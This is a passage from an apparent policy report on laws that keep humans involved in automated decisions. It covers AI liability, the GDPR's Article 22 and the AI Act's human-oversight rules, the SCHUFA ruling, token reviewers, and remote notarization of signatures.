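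The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including those against businesses that use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless professionals still depend on each country's rules.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed moving American law in the other direction. Her RISE Act would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their products make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their systems, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. A professional's involvement would be worth money to the developer, because it would move the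 risk to the professional. Model bills to license AI as a health care provider would instead cap liability.

The American Medical Association, the country's largest organisation of doctors, opposes that kind of transfer. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. If an employer or insurer requires doctors to use a system and the requirement keeps the doctors from preventing harm, the association wants that employer or insurer to be liable.

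### Benavides: a jury divides the blame

Courts can also divide liability. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

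In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot helped drivers stop paying attention. Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict and that Tesla was expected to appeal.

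In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share. Tesla's 33 percent came to $42.6 million, so the jury must have put the victims' total loss at about $129 million and held McGee responsible for about $86 million of it. Few drivers could pay that much, and McGee had already settled. The division was fair to Tesla if the driver was mostly at fault, but a victim relying on the driver's share would collect little of it. The EU directive avoids this problem by letting the victim claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

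The verdict suggests that having a human in charge does not always protect the manufacturer. A jury punished Tesla for making carelessness more likely, and Vasquez's lawyer made a similar complaint about Uber.

### The doctor who overrules a correct machine

Hughes-Williams and Brain note that, according to the UK taskforce, a professional may also be liable for not using AI when other members of the profession would have used it. American law has a precedent from 1932, when a federal appeals court held two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none. With radios, they could have heard a storm forecast. By the same reasoning, a court could find a whole profession careless for adopting a good tool too slowly.

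There is not yet a body of malpractice verdicts that shows how often doctors lose for overruling AI, so the best evidence comes from mock jurors. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor's treatment decision. When software had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more reasonable than doctors who rejected it.

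A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the same problem in radiology. About 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When software had correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, about 73 percent sided with the patient. When the software had also missed the bleed, 50 percent did. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 percent. Overruling the software counted less against the radiologist when participants learned how often it raised false alarms. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so these percentages do not predict how often a doctor would lose.

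They do show how the incentive works. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the software and thinks it has a probability *r* of being right. If *O* is the legal cost of wrongly overruling it and *F* is the cost of wrongly following it, a radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would overrule it when

*r* < *F* / (*F* + *O*).

If *F* and *O* were equal, the radiologist would follow whichever judgment seemed more likely to be right. With *F* at 50 and *O* at 73, as in the brain-bleed case, the threshold falls to about 0.41, so the radiologist would defer to the software even when it was somewhat more likely to be wrong than right. A patient who gets an unnecessary follow-up scan is also less likely to sue than one whose tumour went unnoticed, which would add to the pressure to defer when the software raises an alarm.

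Htin describes the same trap for social workers who use software to predict child abuse. If they override it and a child is hurt, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing the bias. Doctors who fear both kinds of lawsuit have a reason to document why they disagreed, but also to disagree less often. Liability rules that punish people for using independent judgment then work against a law that requires it.

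### Whether liability gives the signer leverage

Some people do get paid for carrying responsibility. In American states where nurse practitioners need a physician's agreement to practise, some pay the physician a monthly fee for it, commonly several hundred dollars or more. The physician may review only a sample of charts. The legal requirement creates this income, but a nurse who finds the fee too high can look for another physician.

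As AI improves, a company has less need for a person who can be sued. Suppose a doctor approves 100,000 AI decisions a year, one in 10,000 causes serious harm, and one in ten victims wins damages, averaging $300,000. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, as much as many doctors earn, so the employer or its insurer has to cover it. If the software improves until only one decision in a million causes serious harm, the expected cost falls to $3,000 a year and insurance becomes cheap. The company can then offer to accept the liability itself, and it needs the doctor's signature only if the law still requires one.

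Insurers may gain more leverage than signers. Htin expects insurers to set premiums according to the safety measures a company adopts. Insurers also see claims from many companies at once. Hughes-Williams and Brain expect them to ask professional firms how they check and audit their AI. An insurer that refuses cover can stop a hospital from using a system, but one doctor who refuses to use it usually can't.

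Liability can still strengthen a refusal. A professional who says "I would lose my licence" gives an employer a reason to believe the refusal is final, and colleagues who face the same penalty have the same reason to refuse. If the threat of prison raised the refusal rate from 90 to 99 percent, a company that could ask ten people to sign a doubtful document would have about a 10 percent chance of getting a signature, down from 65 percent. This works much better when signers know in advance that a particular document is dangerous than when they approve thousands of outputs, nearly all of them correct.

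Vasquez had none of these advantages. Uber's drivers needed an ordinary driving licence and about three weeks of training, and the company had 254 drivers in Tempe for 40 cars. She could take the wheel, but she could not restore the second driver or change the braking limits. She also became liable only after the crash, when she had nothing left to withhold.

Companies that accept Elish's argument can give the human more control or remove the human. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Elish reports that Google had earlier chosen to remove the driver, after deciding that it could not reliably get a person to take over in an emergency. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs taxis in Tempe with nobody in the driver's seat, so there is no driver to charge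 if one crashes.

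## European law on human oversight of automated decisions

In the European Union, a company that uses software to make decisions about people has to comply with two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 limits decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk, and its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the high-risk ones. Both laws exist to protect the people the software affects, and any jobs they preserve are a side effect.

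### A gate and a switch

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

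Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

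*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares two kinds of human involvement to a gate and a switch. A person acts as a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and as a switch if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch that works.

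Baum and Laux count even a routine mandatory sign-off as a gate, because the decision takes effect only once someone has signed. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every refusal is therefore part of the decision, and the company can claim that software did not decide alone. Whether courts accept that claim depends on how they read the word "solely".

One off switch can cover thousands of decisions, with an overseer watching a dashboard and stepping in when something looks wrong while the system keeps deciding. Baum and Laux also describe overseers who only read logs once a week and correct the system's future behaviour. Weekly log reading alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, which requires that an overseer be able to disregard the output in a particular case.

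The EU AI Act requires a minimum number of people in only one situation. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

A bank's credit-scoring software can fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Giving an employee a dashboard and a stop button may satisfy the AI Act, but the GDPR still requires a person to be involved in each refusal unless one of its three exceptions applies.

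### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the weights secret. It said its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no further action, and OQ challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret Article 22.

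In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly serious effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that software produced the score. They found the effect serious enough because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

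The Court's main reason was that counting only the bank's formal refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. A bank employee's involvement could then take the whole process outside Article 22. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

The judgment makes a token human at the bank less useful, because the law can now apply one step earlier, when the score is produced. But it doesn't require anyone to hire loan officers. SCHUFA can still rely on an exception if a valid national law provides one. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German scoring statute was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide. Alternatively, lenders can give their staff enough discretion that a low score no longer settles the outcome. That would keep skilled people in lending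 decisions, but it is the more expensive way to comply.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Europe's data protection authorities had addressed token reviewers before SCHUFA. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, they said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count. The guidelines don't bind courts, but lawyers can cite them as a specific standard.

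An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and said that a team of employees had made the final decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and apparently no one had spoken to the drivers in person. The company therefore had to prove that its reviewers had a real influence on the decisions.

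In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the software had used her data. If the agency claimed that the details were trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to see them and weigh her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

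But these rights apply only when a decision is solely automated. Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems will probably have some human involvement and so fall outside this part of the GDPR. The person affected then has no right under Article 22 to contest the result and may learn little about how the company reached it. The company also makes the initial judgment about whether its own human review is meaningful. The Amsterdam drivers had to sue to win, and most people rejected for a loan or a phone contract won't.

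The AI Act could make token human review easier to detect. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and Bauer notes that both the maker and the user have to retain them for at least six months. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each case, a regulator could calculate the average time spent per case, as journalists did for Cigna's doctors. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a company could not escape the high-risk category by adding a person who has no real power to overturn the output.

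Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the regulators' standard into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also lifts the general restriction on automated decisions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. For decisions that don't use such data, a company must tell people about the automation and let them ask for a human to intervene. A British lender therefore seldom needs a human reviewer until a customer complains, so it has less use for a token one.

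### The delay to the AI Act and the proposal on Article 22

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. According to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards and other support for companies were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, negotiators met on 6 May 2026 and member states confirmed the agreement a week later. The amendment came into force on 27 July.

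| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, Article 22 is the main EU-wide rule on whether a human must take part in a credit or hiring decision. In a separate part of the same package, the Commission proposed to replace the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may use them. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then use software for every loan application without showing that it had no practical alternative, although customers could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards. AK Europa's *Digital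 Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes the change as a move away from a general ban.

The member states appear to have resisted the restructuring of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop it. A later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes in its compromise, and none concerned automated decisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also mentions no change to Article 22.

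The Commission's version could still return as part of a bargain with the European Parliament. Talks can begin only once Parliament's members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

### A model of contracts that promise human backup

Until the AI Act's duties apply, clients have to rely on contracts to find out whether a supplier employs capable people to back up its software. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm in Estonia, built a mathematical model of how far such contracts can work. In the model, a supplier sells work produced by AI, such as a radiology reading, and claims to employ people who can rescue the work when the software fails, but the client cannot check this claim. A supplier that does employ them can show it by promising to pay a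 large sum if the work fails, since a supplier without them would have to pay too often.

Suppose the work is worth *v* and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*. For the client to recover the full loss on average, the promised payment must be at least *v*/*θ*. Bauer writes

*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *s*),

where *θ*₀ is the chance of proving an error with an independent check, and *s* is the degree to which the checker's software makes the same mistakes as the supplier's. If *θ*₀ is 0.85 and *s* is 0.4, *θ* is 0.51 and the promise has to be almost twice the value of the work. It helps the client only if the supplier has enough money or insurance to pay and a court will enforce it.

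American courts generally won't enforce agreed damages far above the real or expected loss. English courts have been more flexible since 2015. They strike down such a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that an English court might treat the upkeep of human backup as such an interest, but only where promises of this kind really do distinguish good suppliers from bad ones. That depends in turn on how much the parties expect courts to enforce. If they expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss, the multiple that courts enforce on average becomes

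*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*),

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is large enough for the promise to work, and *λ* is the extra amount courts allow when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England, because courts there have upheld a default interest rate at four times the normal one.

Expectations then reinforce themselves. With Bauer's English figures, if parties expect a multiple of 1.6, courts enforce about 1.23 on average. No promise works at that level, so the multiple falls to 1, which is plain compensation. If parties expect a multiple of 2, it rises to 2.38, then to about 3.1, and finally to 4. The multiple falls to 1 if parties expect less than 1.77 and rises to 4 if they expect more.

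The main result is that temporary insurance withdrawals could do lasting damage to the market for human backup. In January 2026 insurers began excluding generative AI from some liability policies. If suppliers without cover can pay only 1.5 times the value of the work, large promises are no longer credible, and courts see no working arrangement to protect. In Bauer's example, expectations fall below the dividing line in the third period and keep falling even after the insurance comes back. They recover if cover returns after one period. Adding random shocks to the model makes eventual recovery possible, though it can take a very long time.

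All of this assumes that courts would recognise human backup as a legitimate interest, and Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports that assumption. One ruling to the contrary would leave England in the American position, with no dividing line. The other figures are calibrated guesses rather than estimates from data.

The model covers damages between companies but not the AI Act's own fines, which can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. It also leaves out people such as a rejected loan applicant, who is not a party to the contract. Suppliers can restructure the promise, for example as a price reduction, which the English rule on penalties does not cover. Bauer accepts that the harm from the trap can be no greater than the cost of this redrafting. The model also does not give the number of people a supplier would need to have real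 backup.

### How many people the rules would keep in work

There seems to be no published estimate of this, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a lender receives one million applications a year and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours.

| How the lender uses people | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|
| A person decides every application, taking 10 minutes | about 104 |
| A person approves every application, taking 1 minute | about 10 |
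| Software decides, and a person spends 30 minutes on the 2 percent that applicants contest | about 6 |
| Software decides, and a person checks 1 percent of cases for 10 minutes each | about 1 |

The first row applies only under the strictest reading of Article 22, with no exception available. The third applies under the contract exception, which would become easier to use if the Commission's proposal passed. Sampling like that in the last row may be enough for Article 14 if someone is on duty to stop the system. The real numbers would be higher, because lenders need cover for holidays and staff who understand the software, but the rows differ so much that better assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. These laws probably preserve a few skilled jobs in each organisation. Many smaller employers will give the oversight duty to someone who already works there.

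For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw a program that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the program's typical mistakes and judge borderline cases. The workshops were small and collected opinions about the job rather than measuring accuracy, but they suggest that good oversight needs fewer, more expert people than checking everything would.

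Software could also take over part of that role, though a second program is not always an independent check. Bauer cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. People who know the subject are useful because they are likely to make different mistakes from the software.

Overseers would still have weak bargaining power. The AI Act requires them to be competent but not licensed, so an employer can train a replacement. The employer also grants the overseer's authority to stop the system. EU whistleblower rules protect employees who report a breach of the Act, but that is little help to an overseer whose manager thinks they override the software too often. The AI Act doesn't protect overseers from being dismissed or penalised for doing their job, though lawmakers had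 a precedent in the GDPR. Article 38 of the GDPR gives that protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint.

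## Notaries: electronic signatures and remote notarization

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers who can change a decision, but a notary usually has no say in the decision. Over the past 25 years, most lawmakers have kept the requirement that a notary witness certain signatures, while software has taken over much of the work around it.

### What the stamp is for

The aim of notarization is to prevent fraud and forgery, according to *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a briefing by the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members regulate notaries in most American states. The notary, as a third party, makes sure that the signature is authentic and that the signer understands the document and signs it voluntarily. In 1941, the American legal scholar Lon Fuller described two further purposes of legal formalities, which are to make people pause before a serious commitment and to leave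 evidence for a later dispute.

American notaries need little training. In most states an adult can get a commission by filling in a form, paying a fee and perhaps passing a short test. Notaries who aren't lawyers may not draft the documents they notarize or advise on them. The country has more than four million notaries, about one for every 80 people, and many notarize papers as a small part of an office job.

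In Germany, France, Italy and most other countries whose law descends from Roman law, a notary is a state-appointed lawyer. These civil-law notaries draft the deed, explain it to both sides, refuse unlawful terms and keep the original. A creditor can often enforce such a deed without first winning a lawsuit. German law requires a notary for every sale of land and for founding a limited company. Germany has roughly 6,500 notaries, or about one for every 13,000 people.

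Neither kind of notary has much freedom to refuse. American notaries must accept proper requests in some states, and they must turn down improper ones, such as a request to skip the identity check, according to Legal Professionals, Inc.'s *How to Spot Illegal Notary Requests* (2025). Because the law decides both cases, notaries have little bargaining power.

### Electronic signatures

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, and New York has a similar law. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 sets the same basic rule, that a court may not reject a contract or signature merely because it is electronic. Any sound, symbol or process counts as a signature if a person adopts it intending to sign, so clicking a button can be enough. These laws make exceptions for some documents, including wills.

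Both acts also let notaries sign electronically, but they did not remove state rules that the signer must appear before the notary. For a quarter of a century, the acts have allowed a program to make a binding contract for its owner even if no human looked at that particular deal, but a program still cannot witness the signature on a deed.

The EU's eIDAS regulation, which has governed electronic signatures since 2016, ranks them by security. Only the highest grade, the qualified signature, automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state. To get one, people must first prove their identity to a supervised provider. Only a human being can sign under eIDAS. Companies use electronic seals instead, which software can attach to thousands of invoices without anyone looking at them. A seal shows which company issued a document and whether anyone has altered it since,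 but not that a person agreed to anything.

### How a remote session works

In 2011 Virginia became the first state to let a signer appear before a notary by video. Montana followed in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. When the pandemic closed offices, people still needed to buy houses and sign powers of attorney. Nearly every state without a remote notarization law temporarily allowed some form of it, according to DLA Piper's *Remote notarization is here to stay* (2021), and 36 states had permanent laws by August 2021. By early 2022, 40 states did, according to Anderson's *State of Remote Notarization* (2022), written for the National Notary Association, a trade group.

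A session usually begins without the notary. The signer uploads the document and a photograph of an identity card, and software checks the card for signs of forgery. The signer then answers questions drawn from credit and public records, such as which of four streets they once lived on. Since March 2026, Michigan has allowed software to compare a live image of the signer with the photograph on a government identity card instead (Michigan Notary Association, *Michigan Advances Secure Remote Notarization*, 2026).

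A notary then joins by video, looks at the signer and the card, and asks whether the signer understands the document and is acting freely. The signer signs on screen. The notary adds an electronic signature and seal, which the software binds to the file so that any later change shows. The platform records and stores the call. A bill now before Congress would require notaries to keep the recording for at least five years.

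| Purpose | With paper and ink | In a remote session |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the signer | The notary looks at an identity card | Software tests the card and the signer's answers or face, and the notary looks too |
| Show consent | The notary asks and watches | The notary asks and watches by video |
| Make the signer pause | The signer has to visit a notary | The signer takes a call at home |
| Preserve evidence | A stamp and perhaps a line in a journal | A sealed file and a video recording |

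Software already does most of the work in the first and last rows, and vendors are automating more of it. *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that matches the signer's face repeatedly during the call and looks for deepfakes, to stop an impostor from taking over after the first check. The notary's main remaining task is judging whether the signer is confused or under pressure. Pressure may be harder to notice on a video call than in person, because a relative can stand behind the camera.

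The National Notary Association's *Notaries are more important than ever amid the rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI-assisted fraud increases the need for notaries. Its example is a finance worker in Hong Kong whom criminals tricked into sending them $25 million by using deepfakes of his colleagues on a video call. The case also shows the risk of relying on people to recognise faces on a screen, so it supports meeting a notary in person at least as well as it supports remote notarization.

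Remote notarization also changes how many notaries a country needs. NotaryCam (2026), a large provider, reported more than 238,000 notarizations in 2025. A human still attended every session. At 15 minutes per notarization, that is a year's work for about 37 full-time notaries. At an hour per notarization, including travel to the signer, it would have taken about 149. Both estimates are probably too high, because one session can include several notarizations.

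Platforms that sell directly to the public also charge the signer and pay the notary a portion of the fee, according to the National Notary Association's *Remote Online Notarization* (2012, since updated). State law caps what notaries may charge. California's maximum was $15 per signature in 2026, and the association's *Notary Bulletin* reports that a new law will raise the state's limits in January 2027. Platforms can also supply the witnesses a document needs. Secured Signing introduced a pool of witnesses for online sessions in December 2026, according to *Secured Signing Continues to Grow in 2026* (Berg, 2026).

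### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody read

Paper documents and personal appearance had not guaranteed honest notarization either. In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders usually prove the debt with an affidavit, which is a sworn statement by an employee who claims to know the facts. A notary certifies that the employee swore to it.

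After the housing crash, lenders had more foreclosures than their staff could check. Some employees signed the documents by hand without checking them properly, a practice the press called robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month without checking most of the facts in them and without a notary present. That left less than a minute for each. When his testimony became widely known in September 2010, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large banks soon suspended foreclosures.

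At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents for banks, temporary workers signed other people's names and notaries stamped the documents. One of the workers, Chris Pendley, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he earned $10 an hour and signed the name Linda Green about 4,000 times a day. The company's founder, Lorraine Brown, later went to prison.

Like Cigna's doctors, these signers approved documents in bulk, but here a notary was supposed to provide a second check. That check failed because the notary worked in the same office, for the same employer, and gained nothing by objecting. Most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, which helps explain why the false papers went unnoticed for so long. The signature usually seemed a waste of time, and the employer organised the work on that assumption.

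In February 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went to reducing what borrowers owed or helping them refinance. The agreement kept the human signature. To make it meaningful again, the agreement required signers to review the records and have personal knowledge of what they swore to, and it barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor checked compliance.

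Remote notarization would have made the DocX fraud harder, because the recordings would have shown different people signing as Linda Green, but a video of Stephan would only have shown him signing a form. Utah has a cheaper check that might help. Notaries commissioned there since 6 May 2026 must keep a journal that includes every refusal to notarize, according to the State of Utah's *Notary Journals Required Beginning May 6, 2026* (2026). An inspector could use these journals to identify notaries with thousands of entries and no refusals for further investigation.

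### One state's notary, another state's signer

A Virginia notary can remotely notarize a document for a signer in Mississippi. The notary usually has to be in the state that issued the commission, but the signer can be almost anywhere. The notary follows Virginia's rules, and Mississippi accepts the document as it would one notarized in person in Virginia.

States have recognised each other's notarizations for more than a century, mostly through uniform statutes. *Remote Online Notarization Across State Lines*, by Denvil and DeGroff, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, explains that under these laws a notarization is valid if the notary followed the home state's rules, even if the two states' procedures differ. In 1912 a company challenged a document because the Texas notary was a woman, and North Carolina did not then let women be notaries. North Carolina's Supreme Court accepted the document because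 Texas had appointed her. Denvil and DeGroff conclude that states without remote notarization will probably have to accept remote notarizations from other states. They wrote the article with DocuSign, which sells signing software, but the older cases support their conclusion.

A state can refuse by statute to recognize remote notarizations performed elsewhere. Denvil and DeGroff note that Louisiana's recognition law excluded them. Connecticut bars them for local property sales even if the notary is in another state, according to Motto (2026), in *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*, an article for Proof, a company that sells remote sessions. Without such an exception, a legislature that rejects remote notarization mainly restricts its own notaries, because residents can use notaries in other states. Proof's on-demand notaries hold commissions in five states: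 Florida, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia. This is a mild form of regulatory arbitrage, since the company needs only a few permissive states to serve the whole country.

The number of states that allow remote notarization depends on what one counts. NASS counts 47 and the District of Columbia. Motto's headline figure is 49, but he puts the number with laws in force at 42. California has passed a law that need not take full effect until 2030, and Alabama and Connecticut allow remote notarization only for paper documents.

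In 2010, both chambers of Congress passed a short bill requiring courts to accept notarizations from other states. The bill reached President Obama just as the foreclosure scandal broke, and he refused to sign it, citing the risk to consumers.

The next attempt is the SECURE Notarization Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Kevin Cramer first introduced in March 2020. It would let notaries in every state work remotely, set minimum standards and require courts and states to recognise the results. The House passed a version in 2022, but it did not become law. Cramer and Warner reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the House version was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025) argues that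 the bill is needed because rules and recognition still vary between states. If Denvil and DeGroff are right, the bill would mostly give lenders certainty about something they can already do.

In March 2026, the Trump administration told housing agencies to consider dropping unnecessary ink signatures and standardising their acceptance of remote notarization, in the executive order *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026). Meanwhile, some states are tightening identity checks. In April, Arizona's governor signed a bill that requires a thumbprint in the notary's journal, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

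### Civil-law notaries under pressure from the EU

Civil-law notaries have more to lose. German law sets their fees according to the value of the transaction, and home buyers commonly pay 1.5 to 2 percent of the price for the notary and the land registry together. Notaries may not offer discounts, and the state limits their number. France loosened its limit in 2015 despite strong opposition from notaries, and the number there has since risen by more than half.

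The EU has challenged some of these privileges and accepted others. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that six countries, including France and Germany, could not reserve the profession for their own citizens. In 2017 it let Austria refuse an application to its land register because a Czech lawyer, rather than a notary, had certified the owner's signature. North Carolina, by contrast, had accepted the Texas notary's stamp in 1912. The power to refuse foreign certifications protects local notaries from being undercut by professionals in neighbouring countries.

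The main dispute has been over company formation. A 2019 EU directive required member states to let people found certain limited companies entirely online. *Electronic Filings in EU Company Law and the 28th Regime Option* (Kononov, 2025), whose case studies include Germany and Belgium, finds that countries applied it unevenly and often restrictively. Germany complied in 2022 by moving the notary onto a video call. Founders prove their identity with the chip in an electronic identity card, and the notary reads the deed aloud and answers questions. The law requires notaries to use a system run by their own federal chamber, and limits them to companies and founders with a connection to their district. So no German equivalent of Proof can hire a few notaries to serve the whole country, and German notaries have kept the control of the customer that American notaries lost to the platforms.

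On 18 March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc., an optional type of company with one set of rules across the EU. According to the Commission's *EU Inc*, founders could register online in under 48 hours, for less than €100 and with no minimum capital. The fast procedure uses standard articles of association and still includes preventive checks, according to Pargade's *The 28th Company Law Regime*, a summary by a French notary's office. A notary could conceivably make those checks, but less than €100 for the whole procedure would not pay for much advice.

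The Council of the Notariats of the EU (CNUE) defended official checks before registration in 2025, while Parliament was preparing its own recommendations. Five days after the proposal, it complained of "unfair competition with existing national company forms", according to Agence Europe's *Council of Notariats of EU concerned about proposed 28th regime for companies* (2026). Preventive checks have a purpose, since shell companies are useful for laundering money. But software is good at checking a standard form against a register, and most founders who use model articles need little advice. Notaries have a stronger case for their role in house sales, where an inexperienced buyer may be committing most of a lifetime's savings.

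Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, has a similar tradition. Its "authentic act", which a person signs before a notary and two witnesses, carries special weight as evidence. The Louisiana Legislature's *SCR35* (2026) asked the state's law institute to study whether people should be able to execute some of these acts remotely.

### Whether software may notarize

No jurisdiction appears to let software perform the notarial act itself. Michigan's new standards assign the face comparison to a program, but a notary still has to take the call. The Senate's version of the SECURE Act defines a notary public as "an individual" whom a state has commissioned. In a presentation to state officials, NPA (2026), a notary organisation, listed the possible loss of notaries' personal judgment among the negative effects of AI.

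A single state could change this by commissioning a program as a notary. If Nevada did so, the program could take calls from every state at once, and its clients could reasonably argue that the usual recognition rules required other states to accept its notarizations. Those states could respond that their laws recognise only human officers, or they could pass an exception like Connecticut's. The SECURE Act might help them, because its guarantee of recognition would cover only notarizations by individuals.

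Legislatures have usually found it simpler to remove the need for a notary than to automate the notary's work. Since 1976, U.S. federal law has let people replace most sworn affidavits with an unnotarized written declaration under penalty of perjury. Danes have transferred houses through an online land register since 2009, signing with a national digital identity, and the system approves many of the filings automatically. Estonians can found a company the same way. Both countries had already given nearly every adult a secure electronic identity, so people no longer needed a notary to establish who was signing. The United States has no such national system, which gives American notaries some protection beyond what notary statutes provide.

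## Railway and airline crews: laws that fix how many people must be aboard

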